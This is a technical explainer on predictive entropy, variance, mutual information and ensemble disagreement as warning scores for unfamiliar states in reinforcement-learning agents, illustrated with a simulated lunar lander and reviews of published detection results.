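# Predictive entropy and variance as warnings of unfamiliar states in sequential decision-making

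## Agents, unfamiliar states and warning scores

Predictive entropy and predictive variance measure how widely a model's predictions spread. Engineers use both as warning signs in agents, which are systems such as robots or game-playing programs that choose one action after another. An agent can meet situations that its training did not cover, and a neural network will still produce an action in them, whether or not it is a good one. A common safeguard is to compute an uncertainty score at every step and raise an alarm when the score is high. The alarm's reliability depends on what has gone wrong, because a high score, an unfamiliar situation and a dangerous one only sometimes coincide.

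### A lander with a changed engine

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of sequential decision-making. It consists of states, actions, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Reinforcement learning is a trial-and-error search for a policy with a high expected return, where the return is the sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + ….

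In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) trained a policy to land a simulated lunar lander, a common test problem, and then injected faults to see which detectors would respond. Eight numbers describe the lander's state: two for position, two for velocity, one each for tilt and rate of turn, and two that show whether each leg touches the ground. The policy has four actions: fire the left, right or main engine, or do nothing.

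Suppose the main engine changes after training, so that each burst moves the craft twice as far. One of the benchmark's faults works much like this, stretching the change of state only on steps where the policy commands the main engine. In the notation above, P(s′ | s, a) changes when a is the main engine, but the policy and the transition probabilities for the other three actions stay the same.

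### How an agent produces its own unfamiliar inputs

Unlike an image classifier, the lander affects its own inputs, because its action at one step helps determine the state at the next. With the changed engine, a burst meant to slow the descent sends the craft upward. The policy's correction also overshoots, and the craft reaches a combination of speed and tilt that rarely occurred in training. The policy had little training data from such states, so its next error is likely to be larger.

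An agent can reach unfamiliar states without any fault. In imitation learning, a policy learns by copying an expert's recorded actions, so its training data contain only states that the expert visited. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes how small departures from the expert's path lead the learner into states where it is less accurate, which causes further departures.

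How fast the errors grow depends on the problem. Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that, for discrete choices, the gap between training error and error in use grows at most polynomially with the number of steps. For continuous actions, such as steering angles or motor forces, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) that the errors can grow much faster. In some control problems, any smooth, deterministic imitator makes errors in use that are exponentially larger, in the number of steps, than its errors on the expert's data. This holds even when the physical system damps disturbances by itself.

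Their proof uses two possible systems, each with an expert whose policy would destabilise the other system. The learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which system it faces. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not imitate the expert, and any policy that imitates well destabilises one of the two. This is a worst-case theorem, and Simchowitz and colleagues also describe ways to avoid the problem, using either demonstrations that cover the states widely enough or policies that commit to several actions at a time. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes the standard remedy, data aggregation (DAgger). Engineers run the learned policy, ask the expert for the right action in the states the policy reached, and retrain with the new data added.

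The faster an error grows, the less time there is for a warning. An error that doubles at every step grows from a millimetre to about a metre in ten steps.

### What can change

Researchers use "distribution shift" for several different things. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) classifies shifts by which mechanism changed: the one that sets the starting state, produces the observation, carries out the policy, moves the environment to its next state, or gives the reward. It treats newly visited states as a consequence, never as a source of shift. This usefully separates unfamiliar states from changed mechanisms. A lander that reaches an odd tilt through its own small errors is in an unfamiliar state, although no mechanism has changed. The changed engine first fires in a familiar state, but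 the process is already out-of-distribution (OOD).

The changes that matter most for alarms include corrupted observations, action faults and altered dynamics. In a corrupted observation, the craft is fine but the input is false, as when an altimeter fails and reads zero. In an action fault, the policy commands the left engine but something else fires. In altered dynamics, the command goes through but the world responds differently, as with the changed engine. Logs often record only the command, so an action fault and altered dynamics both appear as an ordinary command followed by an odd movement, and one step is not enough for a detector using those logs to tell them apart.

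The remaining change is harder to detect because the state looks familiar but the learned behaviour is wrong in it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an experiment in which a video-game agent was rewarded only for collecting a coin, which was normally at the end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still went to the end of the level. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this goal misgeneralisation, meaning competent behaviour toward an unintended goal. The agent's action probabilities need not spread out when this happens. Similarly, if the lander's pad were moved ten metres to the right and the eight numbers did not reflect the move, no score computed from those numbers could detect it.

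An example from Wibowo and colleagues shows that even two simultaneous changes can go unnoticed. At first, an agent starts 70% of its runs on the left and 30% on the right, and its camera shows the correct side. Later, the proportions are reversed and the camera image is mirrored, so the camera still shows "left" at the start of 70% of runs. The change becomes visible only when the agent moves and the image shifts the wrong way.

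### New, wrong and dangerous

A state is new if the training data contain few states like it. A prediction is wrong if the outcome differs from it. Acting is dangerous if the likely outcome is harmful. Any one of these can be true for the lander without the other two.

If a craft drifts far to one side at high altitude, beyond any training flight, its state is new, but gravity and the engines work as before, and a good dynamics model still predicts every step. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) identifies this as a gap in detectors that rely on transition models alone.

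If the changed engine first fires high above the ground in mid-course, the prediction is wrong even though the state is familiar, and there is ample room to recover. Large prediction errors also have benign causes, such as a limited model or an action whose effects are hard to learn.

In the final case, the lander is falling fast a few metres above the ground. It crashed this way many times early in training, so the data contain plenty of such states and the model predicts the crash accurately. Entropy and variance are therefore both low, even though the lander will crash.

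The clearest evidence that uncertainty and novelty differ in practice comes from classifiers. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that a network trained on cats and dogs measures its doubt between "cat" and "dog", not whether the picture shows either, so it may give a confident answer for an aeroplane. In their tests on photographs, familiar images that contained several objects received high uncertainty, and the scores separated them from images of unseen classes only slightly better than chance. At thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, over 60% of unfamiliar ones were also accepted on average. *Position* (2026) also argues that predictive uncertainty mixes ambiguity within a domain with doubt about whether an input belongs to it.

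These were classifiers, not agents, but a policy that assigns probabilities to four engine commands has the same structure. Its entropy measures uncertainty about which command to choose, so it can be high even when nothing is wrong, if two commands would work equally well.

Agents add a complication because a value function depends on future states as well as the current one. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where a step is ordinary but the state's estimated value is very uncertain because of unfamiliar states further along the path. Under the paper's definition, an alarm at that step is false, though an operator might still find the early warning useful. The paper also considers the reverse case, in which the value estimate is confident but the transition was improbable in training.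 One possible explanation is that the environment has changed, which an estimator fitted to the old environment cannot detect.

### Two sources of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment, such as turbulence. A million recorded landings would show how often gusts tip the craft left or right, but not which way the next gust will tip it. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) lists random rewards, random transitions and the policy's own random choices as sources of aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. If the craft almost never tilted past 60 degrees in training flights, a dynamics model has little basis for predicting how it responds at those angles, and recorded flights at such tilts would help. A warning of unfamiliar states needs to measure epistemic uncertainty separately, because a score that combines the two will raise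 alarms in every storm.

Whether more data reduces epistemic uncertainty depends on which data is added, as Young (2026) shows in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. In Young's construction, a hidden fair coin decides the label at point 1, while every training example comes from point 0, where the labels are unrelated coin flips. Uncertainty about the label at point 1 is one full bit, and it is epistemic because anyone who saw the hidden coin would have none. More examples from point 0 don't reduce it, but a single example from point 1 removes it. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) reports a defence of the usual distinction, in which more data reduces epistemic but not aleatoric uncertainty. On that defence, "reducible" always means reducible within a stated modelling setup. The paper itself argues that one must name the resource that would reduce the uncertainty.

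The changed engine is similar to Young's example but somewhat worse. One burst of the new engine provides a good deal of information about it that no number of flights with the old engine could. Young's learner considers both possibilities from the start, but a dynamics model fitted to one engine may not represent any other, in which case its predictions show little uncertainty of any kind. Li and colleagues similarly argue that unlimited familiar data would eliminate a model's uncertainty about its own parameters, even though unfamiliar inputs would still exist.

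### From score to alarm

A warning system consists of a detector, an alarm threshold h and a fallback. The detector computes a score Sₜ at each step t, and the alarm sounds when Sₜ ≥ h. The fallback then takes over, which may mean stopping, switching to a simpler controller or calling a person. Engineers commonly choose h from scores on normal flights.

A score's inputs determine when it can respond. A policy's entropy depends only on the current state. Disagreement among several dynamics models depends on the state and the chosen action, and Mittag and colleagues note that it does not compare the predictions with the state that actually follows. So at the first burst of the changed engine, disagreement is the same as it would be with the original engine. It can rise later if the craft enters unfamiliar states. Prediction error uses the next state, so it can respond to the first burst, but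 only after the burst has happened.

### Ranking cases and stating probabilities

Discrimination is how well a score ranks the cases that deserve an alarm above those that do not. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen case that deserves an alarm scores higher than a randomly chosen one that does not. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A second measure, the false-positive rate at 95% detection, is the share of normal cases that trigger an alarm when the threshold is set to catch 95% of abnormal ones. A score with no information gets about 95% on this measure. Li and colleagues' figure of over 60% swaps the normal and abnormal groups.

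Calibration concerns the numbers themselves. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that predictions with stated confidence p should be correct about p of the time. A score can be good at one and bad at the other. The following invented figures are for 400 landings, 100 of each type, with a score that gives the probability of failure.

| Approach | Stated probability of failure | Failures in 100 landings |
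|---|---|---|
| Calm, upright | 0.2% | 2 |
| Light turbulence | 1% | 10 |
| Strong turbulence | 4% | 40 |
| Strong turbulence, steep tilt | 9% | 90 |

The score ranks the four approaches in the right order, but every probability it gives is ten times too low. Its AUROC for separating failed landings from successful ones is 0.90, and it falls short of 1 only because chance decides the outcome of each landing. Multiplying every stated probability by ten would leave the AUROC at 0.90 because, as *PredictaBoard* (2025) points out, rescaling that preserves order does not affect the measure.

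Miscalibrated probabilities can change decisions. Suppose the operators accept up to four needless handovers to a backup controller for each failure avoided, which means handing over when the probability of failure exceeds 20%. Correct probabilities would trigger a handover in the last two rows, which cover 130 of the 142 failures. The stated probabilities never reach 20%, so the backup controller never takes over. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example in which dividing a cancer model's probabilities by 100 leaves its AUROC unchanged, but women at extreme risk would receive advice against advanced surgery.

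Ranking is enough for an engineer reviewing the 50 most suspicious flights, or for a planner choosing the least risky of several routes. It is also enough when the threshold is a high percentile of scores on normal flights, because only the order of the scores then matters. The numbers themselves must be correct when someone weighs a risk against a cost or combines several risks. For example, the chance of at least one failure in ten landings in light turbulence is 10% by the stated figures but 65% by the true ones.

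A detector can also rank faulty states above normal ones well but raise its alarm late. In one of the lander tests by Mittag and colleagues, a fault stretched every movement of the craft. A detector based on prediction error reached an AUROC of 0.927 against fault-free flights at the same time steps, with a false-positive rate of 17% at 95% detection. Its alarm came on average 297 steps after the fault began, out of 334 that remained. The alarm was late because its threshold was the highest score seen on held-out normal flights. A detector that summarised recent observations had a slightly lower AUROC, 0.899, but raised its alarm after 27 steps.

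## What entropy and variance measure

Entropy and variance each reduce a set of predicted probabilities to one number, and engineers cannot tell from that number alone why the predictions are spread out. They can recover part of the reason by using several models and separating the randomness that each model predicts from the differences between the models.

### Splitting entropy and variance

For a model that gives probabilities p₁, …, p_K to K possible outcomes, the entropy in bits is

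H = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ.

An outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0 bits, a fair coin flip has 1 bit, and a choice among four equally likely engine commands has 2 bits. For continuous outcomes, an integral replaces the sum.

Suppose an engineer has several dynamics models with different parameters θ. Each takes the state and action, written together as x, and gives probabilities for the outcome Y. Averaging those probabilities yields a combined prediction, and the entropy of that combined prediction is the predictive entropy. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, split it into two parts:

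H(Y | x) = E_θ( H(Y | x, θ) ) + I(Y; θ | x).

The first part, the average of the models' own entropies, estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the mutual information between the outcome and the parameters. It measures how much learning which model is right would reduce uncertainty about the outcome, on average, and it is zero when all the models give the same probabilities. Mutual information is symmetric, so it also measures how much observing the outcome would reduce uncertainty about which model is right.

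The law of total variance gives a matching split:

Var(Y | x) = E_θ( Var(Y | x, θ) ) + Var_θ( E(Y | x, θ) ).

Suppose one model predicts that a burst of the lander's main engine will add 1.0 m/s of upward speed and another predicts 2.0 m/s, each with a variance of 0.04. The average predicted variance is 0.04 and the variance of the two means is 0.25, for a total of 0.29. Nearly all of the total comes from disagreement between the models, which data from a few recorded bursts would resolve.

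If every prediction is a bell curve for a single quantity, entropy and variance rank states identically, because the curve's entropy depends only on its variance. They behave differently when a prediction has two peaks. Suppose half the people demonstrating a task steer left around an obstacle and half steer right. Moving the two routes further apart increases the variance, but the entropy stops changing once the peaks no longer overlap. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) uses an entropy score for robot actions for this reason.

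Depeweg and colleagues tested the entropy split on a small simulated system with 7,500 recorded random moves. An agent that crosses the upper edge of a square returns to the bottom, which makes movement near that edge hard to learn. Mutual information was highest in a corner on the upper edge, although data were scarcest in a corner on the lower edge. It reflected how much the model still had to learn, which is not quite the same as how rare the state was. Using mutual information to choose which new data to collect produced a better model than using total entropy, with a test log-likelihood of 1.18 against 0.57 (higher is better).

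### Three cases with two models

Two models that predict whether the lander will tip left or right are enough to show what the split can detect.

| Situation | Model A, left/right | Model B, left/right | Predictive entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gusty wind | 50/50 | 50/50 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Conflicting models | 100/0 | 0/100 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
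| Shared confidence in a new state | 99/1 | 99/1 | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0 |

In the gusty wind, both models give left and right equal probability, and more data would not change that. In the conflict, each model assigns probability 1 to a different direction, but their average is also 50/50, so the predictive entropy is 1 bit in both situations. An alarm based on predictive entropy therefore sounds in both, while one based on mutual information sounds only in the conflict. If left counts as 1 and right as 0, the total variance is also the same in both situations, at 0.25, but it consists entirely of average predicted variance in the wind and entirely of variance of the means in the conflict.

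Neither alarm sounds in the new state because both models were trained on the same flights and extrapolate from them in the same way. Their shared prediction may be correct. If it is wrong, an alarm would have warned of the error only if its threshold were so low that it sounded in almost every state.

Mutual information also has an upper limit. *Position* points out that disagreement among M models can add at most log M to the entropy, which is 1 bit for two models. Once the two models contradict each other completely, mutual information cannot rise further in an even less familiar state, but the variance of the means can.

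Mutual information is not a pure measure of ignorance either. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) shows that it depends on the randomness of the true process as well as on how far the models' predictions vary. For example, if two models give an outcome probabilities of 45% and 55%, their mutual information is about 0.007 bits. If they give it 5% and 15%, their mutual information is about 0.021 bits, three times as much, although the gap is still ten percentage points.

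### Ambiguous inputs

Many detectors use total entropy anyway. In the workshop paper *On Pitfalls in OoD Detection: Entropy Considered Harmful*, Kirsch, Mukhoti and colleagues (2021) argued that these detectors misclassify ambiguous but familiar inputs as unfamiliar. To show this, they built Dirty-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with many added images that could be read as more than one digit.

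A longer companion paper, *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021), showed pictures of clothing to networks trained on these digits. A single network's entropy was high for the ambiguous digits, as it should be, but arbitrary for the clothing. The same unfamiliar picture could get low entropy from one network and high entropy from another trained on the same data.

Standard benchmarks hide the problem because they contain few ambiguous images. Mukhoti and colleagues trained ensembles of five networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and tested how well each measure distinguished photographs of house numbers from CIFAR-10 images. Predictive entropy had an AUROC of 0.977 and mutual information 0.972, so the benchmark gave no reason to prefer mutual information. The supplement to the later version, *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*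 (2023), surveyed detection papers and found only two that had tried mutual information with ensembles.

Mutual information does not reliably solve the problem either. *Position* describes a test with the same two image collections and a five-model ensemble, in which house numbers made up a fifth of the images. The house numbers did not have systematically higher mutual information than the familiar photographs, and mutual information rose with average entropy rather than varying independently. Rejecting images in order of mutual information left the ensemble less accurate on the remaining images than rejecting them by average entropy did. This comparison somewhat favours average entropy, since removing ambiguous familiar images that the classifier gets wrong also raises accuracy. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with an AUROC of 0.972, and differences in the networks or their training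 may be responsible.

According to Mukhoti and colleagues, *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) defends the simplest scores, the entropy and highest class probability of a single network, although a score based on the density of training data did better in that paper's experiments.

### The entropy of a policy

A policy that assigns probabilities to actions already has an entropy, so it can supply a warning score without any extra model:

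H(π(s)) = −Σₐ π(a | s) log π(a | s).

In *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020) gave the name PEOC to the method of using a policy's entropy to detect unfamiliar states. They reasoned that good behaviour is mostly non-random, so training should lower the policy's entropy in the states it visits. If entropy stays higher in other states, a threshold can separate familiar states from unfamiliar ones.

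Sedlmeier and colleagues tested the idea on CoinRun, a platform game that generates new levels automatically. They trained 40 agents with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and kept the 8 that reached the maximum return. Each agent trained for 2.5 million steps on only four levels. They treated states from an agent's four training levels as familiar and states from newly generated levels as unfamiliar.

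The entropy of the finished policies had a median AUROC of 0.63, and the eight values ranged from 0.52 to 0.76. An autoencoder, which compresses images and flags those it reconstructs badly, reached 0.65. A detector called SO-GAAL, fitted to the familiar images, reached 0.69. The best median, 0.74, came from the entropy of policy snapshots that Sedlmeier and colleagues had saved after the first training update.

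Entropy in training fell, as the hypothesis required, but detection got worse. Competence cannot have made the network decisive when it had barely begun to learn the game, so the 0.74 must reflect something else. Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest that the early network responds to general image features that happen to separate old levels from new ones, and that later training replaces these with features useful for playing. Detection may also have worsened because the finished policies became decisive on new levels too.

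Policy entropy is still used as a score. *YRC-Bench* (2025), which compares rules for deciding when a weaker agent should hand control to an expert, includes it alongside OOD detection. But its meaning depends on how the policy was trained. Suppose the lander is high up and slightly off course, and it would land equally well whether it fired the left engine now or waited one step. Any mixture of the two actions earns the same return, so one training run may produce a policy that chooses each half the time, with 1 bit of entropy, and another may produce a policy that always fires, with zero entropy. Neither value is evidence about whether the state is familiar.

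Some training methods reward randomness directly so that agents keep exploring. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the agent receives its ordinary reward plus α times its policy's entropy, and the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α), where Q is the action's value, including future rewards for randomness. If one of two actions is better by 1 unit, an agent with α = 1 chooses it 73% of the time, and the policy's entropy is 0.84 bits. With α = 0.2, the agent chooses it 99.3% of the time and the entropy falls to 0.06 bits, although the state is equally familiar. A deterministic policy has zero entropy in every state, including states that did not appear in training.

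The entropy of language-model agents also depends on their training. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) compared agents that had different supervised training followed by the same kind of reinforcement learning, and their entropies differed on the same recorded runs. An alarm threshold chosen for one policy therefore needs to be set again for the next, even if the task has not changed.

### Uncertain labels and unfamiliar origins

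Li and colleagues object that being uncertain about an input's label is different from being uncertain about its origin. Separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty does not answer this more basic objection. In their work, the AUROC for distinguishing familiar photographs with several valid labels, taken from the standard ImageNet collection, from images of unseen classes was only about 0.6.

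Confident answers on unfamiliar images were also common. On photographs of striped textures, which belonged to no training class, the scores did about as well as chance. In a smaller experiment, a network trained to tell cars from trucks classified dogs as trucks almost as confidently as it did real trucks. The share of unfamiliar images that passed as familiar averaged over 60%, but it varied widely across the 14 models and three image collections. For entropy, it was 31% for one model on textures and 86% for another on unseen ImageNet-like classes, so a result on one benchmark is a poor guide to performance on other kinds of unfamiliar input.

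The objection fits dynamics models less well than policies. A dynamics model predicts what will happen next, and operators want to know when that prediction is unreliable, so uncertainty about the output is closer to what they need. That uncertainty still doesn't establish where the data came from, as the lander's changed engine shows.

### A signal that weakens with more data

Li and colleagues found that collecting more familiar data can make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect, which should not happen if epistemic uncertainty is the same as unfamiliarity. They took image features from a trained network and fitted a final layer to distinguish aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, keeping a distribution over that layer's parameters instead of one best estimate. As the training set grew, the distribution narrowed and detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single model with fixed parameters.

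A model with one unknown shows why this happens and where the effect is limited. Suppose y = wx plus noise of variance σ², and the n training examples are all at x = 1 or x = −1. With little prior knowledge of w, the epistemic variance of a prediction at x is approximately σ²x²/n.

| Training examples | Epistemic variance at x = 1 | Epistemic variance at x = 10 | Total variance at x = 1 | Total variance at x = 10 |
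|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01σ² | σ² | 1.01σ² | 2σ² |
| 10,000 | 0.0001σ² | 0.01σ² | 1.0001σ² | 1.01σ² |

The point x = 10 is equally far from the training data in both rows. With 100 examples, its total variance is about twice that of a familiar point. With 10,000, the difference is only 1%, and slight variation in noise from state to state would hide it. The epistemic part is still 100 times larger at x = 10 than at the familiar point, so it still ranks the two correctly. But it is also 100 times smaller than it was with 100 examples, so an alarm with a threshold chosen on the smaller data set would not go off there.

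The model's predictive variance at x = 10 is low because it is fitted to so much data near zero and assumes a straight line everywhere. If the true relationship bends beyond x = 1, that low variance is unjustified, and no number of examples at x = 1 or −1 would reveal the bend.

In neural networks too, the size of a score can change without a matching change in how well it ranks inputs. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, trained ensembles of networks of different widths on handwritten digits. As the networks got wider, mutual information shrank, but the AUROC of mutual information for detecting clothing improved slightly. In another experiment, Kirsch divided 24 larger networks into groups and measured disagreement between the groups' averaged predictions. Larger groups gave more similar averages, so mutual information fell, and the AUROC slowly fell too.

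*On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) found that epistemic uncertainty from several leading methods did not show the expected steady decline as the training set grew, at least in the small networks it tested. An engineer who retrains an agent on more flights therefore cannot predict from theory alone how much the uncertainty scores will change, and cannot always tell whether they will rise or fall.

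### Failure or origin

One reply to Li and colleagues is that an operator needs to know whether an output is wrong, and that the input's origin matters only as a clue to this. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) define a network's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct, and argue that engineers should judge monitors by how well they reject inputs outside that scope. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) similarly calls "out-of-distribution" a misnomer for many applications and proposes a definition based on the model's performance.

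Guérin and colleagues illustrate the difference with brightened photographs. Their classifier was right on 93.7% of the original photographs, 80.4% of the moderately brightened ones and 37.9% of the most strongly brightened ones. If the moderately brightened photographs count as unfamiliar, a detector that perfectly separates them from the originals will reject about four correct answers for every wrong one. It will also accept every wrong answer on the originals.

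Some of the evidence against uncertainty scores looks less damaging if the scores are judged by whether they predict failure rather than whether they detect unfamiliar inputs. When a photograph has several valid labels, the classifier may well choose one that the test counts as wrong, so a high score can be useful. The dogs classified as trucks are failures by either standard. Li and colleagues accept part of this argument, noting that many applications would be better served by a model that copes with a mild shift than by one that only flags it.

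Failure is harder to define for agents because a single action usually has no correct answer to check against, and its consequences may appear hundreds of steps later. A dynamics model is easier to check, since the next state shows whether its prediction was right without a human label. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) argue in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* for judging the competence of the whole robot in unfamiliar conditions rather than each learned component by itself.

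In the CoinRun experiments, every state from a new level counted as unfamiliar, even if the agent could play that level perfectly. If entropy were judged by whether it predicts failure, low entropy in such a state would be correct. The AUROC of 0.63 therefore does not show how well policy entropy predicts lost games. Sedlmeier and colleagues wrote that it would be extremely valuable to separate new states that a policy can handle from those it cannot.

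Whether an observation is unfamiliar still matters to an agent when it gives earlier warning of failure. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* looks for observations that differ from familiar ones in ways likely to harm performance. It notes that several unfamiliar observations in a row can cause compounding errors from which the policy cannot recover, so a monitor that waits for a clearly wrong action may respond too late. But judging a monitor by whether it detects failures rather than unfamiliar observations does not help when two models share a confident mistake. If both give 99% to the wrong outcome, their entropy is 0.08 bits and their mutual information is zero under either standard.

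## Disagreement between ensemble members

An ensemble can warn of an error only if its members make different errors. Engineers therefore try to train members that agree where there is training data and differ elsewhere. Fitting that data produces the agreement, but the differences depend on how they set up the ensemble.

### Building an ensemble

A deep ensemble consists of K networks with the same architecture, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. In a bootstrapped ensemble, each network also gets its own training set of N examples, drawn with replacement from the N originals. On average, this set contains about 63% of the originals, some of them more than once.

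To score a state and action, the engineer runs all K networks and takes the variance of their means. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes this for dynamics models as

u(s, a) = (1/K) Σₖ ‖μₖ(s, a) − μ̄(s, a)‖²,

where μₖ is member k's prediction and μ̄ is the average prediction. Suppose five members predict how much upward speed a burst of the lander's engine will add. For an upright craft they predict 0.98, 0.99, 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 m/s, with a variance of 0.0002. At a steep tilt they predict 0.2, 0.6, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8 m/s, with a variance of 0.32. The average is the same, but the disagreement is 1,600 times larger. Near the upright examples, training pulled every member toward the recorded outcomes. At the steep tilt, the predictions depend mostly on the starting weights and on which examples each member happened to draw.

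The main drawback is that K networks need about K times as much computation as one. One way to reduce this is to let the members share most of their layers and give each its own output layer, or "head". Another is Monte Carlo dropout. During training, dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each update. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing so when the network is in use, runs the same input several times, and takes the variance of the outputs.

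Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the variance from dropout does not depend on the amount of data in the way epistemic uncertainty should. Copying every training example ten times does not change the average training loss, so the best weights stay the same and, with a fixed dropout rate, the outputs vary exactly as much as before. Osband and colleagues call the example somewhat contrived, but an agent that uses dropout this way cannot distinguish one observation from a thousand identical ones. Concrete dropout, a variant of the method, learns the dropout rate from the data.

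### Ensembles of dynamics models

The standard design for dynamics models is PETS ("probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling"), from Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. It uses five bootstrapped networks, each trained to output a mean and a variance for the next state that maximize the likelihood of the recorded transitions. The variance output represents aleatoric uncertainty, and differences between the members represent epistemic uncertainty. Chua and colleagues warn that a single network's variance output takes arbitrary values on out-of-distribution inputs, so it cannot replace the ensemble as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

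At every time step, the planner proposes many sequences of future actions. For each sequence, it creates 20 simulated copies of the current state, called particles, and moves each one forward by sampling from an ensemble member's predicted distribution. It scores each sequence by its particles' average total reward, then samples new sequences close to the best ones and repeats the process. The agent carries out only the first action of the best sequence, observes the real next state and plans again. After each trial, the networks train again on the enlarged data set.

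A particle can keep the same member throughout or switch at random at each step, and the choice affects how far the predictions spread. Suppose one member wrongly predicts a drift of 1 cm to the left per step and another predicts 1 cm to the right. After 100 steps, particles that kept their member are a metre off to the left or right, while those that switched are typically about 10 cm off because their errors partly cancel. Keeping members fixed also lets engineers separate the two kinds of uncertainty over a whole path, by comparing the members' average positions with the scatter around each average.

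PETS reached the final performance of PPO, which uses no dynamics model, in fewer than 100 trials on all four simulated tasks. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, it needed 125 times less data than PPO. Ensembles of probabilistic networks did best on every task except balancing a pole on a cart, and single networks without a variance output did worst. These results are good evidence that ensembles help agents learn from little data, but weaker evidence that disagreement warns of unfamiliar states, because the PETS planner maximises average predicted reward and does not penalise disagreement.

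### Ensembles of value functions

A value function Q(s, a) estimates the return that follows an action, so disagreement between value functions reflects uncertainty about everything that may happen afterwards. The network learns Q(s, a) from the target r + γQ(s′, a′), the observed reward plus its own discounted estimate for the next state. Researchers also call this bootstrapping, although it does not involve resampling the data.

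*Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2019), one of the first tests of such scores on reinforcement-learning agents, used a small grid with a wall down the middle. Agents trained with the start on the left and the goal on the right, and the test swapped the two sides. Networks with ten bootstrapped heads had higher average variance in the swapped grid throughout training, and their variance in the familiar grid fell as they learned. Neither ordinary nor concrete dropout did this reliably, since variance was sometimes higher in the familiar grid and sometimes rose with training. However, the paper compared averages over 30 runs, which do not show how many individual states a threshold would misclassify.

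A follow-up, *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2020), set an alarm threshold one standard deviation above the average uncertainty score in training. It added a lunar lander whose state included the position of the landing pad, so the network could in principle detect a moved pad. It measured detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unfamiliar states caught. On the lander, the best bootstrapped ensemble reached 0.903 for the largest shift, while concrete dropout scored between 0.280 and 0.484. On the grid, bootstrapped ensembles ranged from 0.674 for the smallest shift to 0.958. An alarm that sounded in every state would score 0.67 if half the states were unfamiliar, so 0.674 is unimpressive.

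### When members agree and are wrong

Different starting weights and resampled data do not remove errors that come from a shared architecture or shared recordings. If a faulty sensor distorted the recordings, all the members learn the distortion. For a single quantity with true value y, the members' average squared error splits exactly into two parts:

(1/K) Σₖ (μₖ − y)² = u + (μ̄ − y)².

Disagreement, u, is only the first part of the members' average squared error. The second part is the squared error of their mean prediction. If the five members above predict about 1.0 m/s and the true gain is 2.0 m/s, u is 0.0002 and the second part is about 1.

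Ensemble members can also agree confidently because of how networks extrapolate. Most networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU network therefore divides its input space into regions and is linear within each one. Any straight line leading away from the data eventually stays in a single region, where the outputs change at a constant rate. In a classifier, the gap between two classes' scores then usually keeps growing. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives the leading class a probability of 88%, and a gap of 10 gives it more than 99.99%. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that such classifiers almost always make high-confidence predictions far from their training data.

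A policy ensemble has the same weakness if all its members favour the same engine command in a distant state. Dynamics models do better because their outputs have no upper limit. If two members extrapolate with different slopes, the variance of their means eventually grows with the square of the distance from the data. If the slopes are nearly equal, the growth may start too late to be useful.

Osband and colleagues identified a further problem in tasks where rewards are rare. If an agent has never received a reward, every recorded reward is zero, so the resampled data also contain only zeros. The members may then all learn to predict zero everywhere, including in states the agent has never visited.

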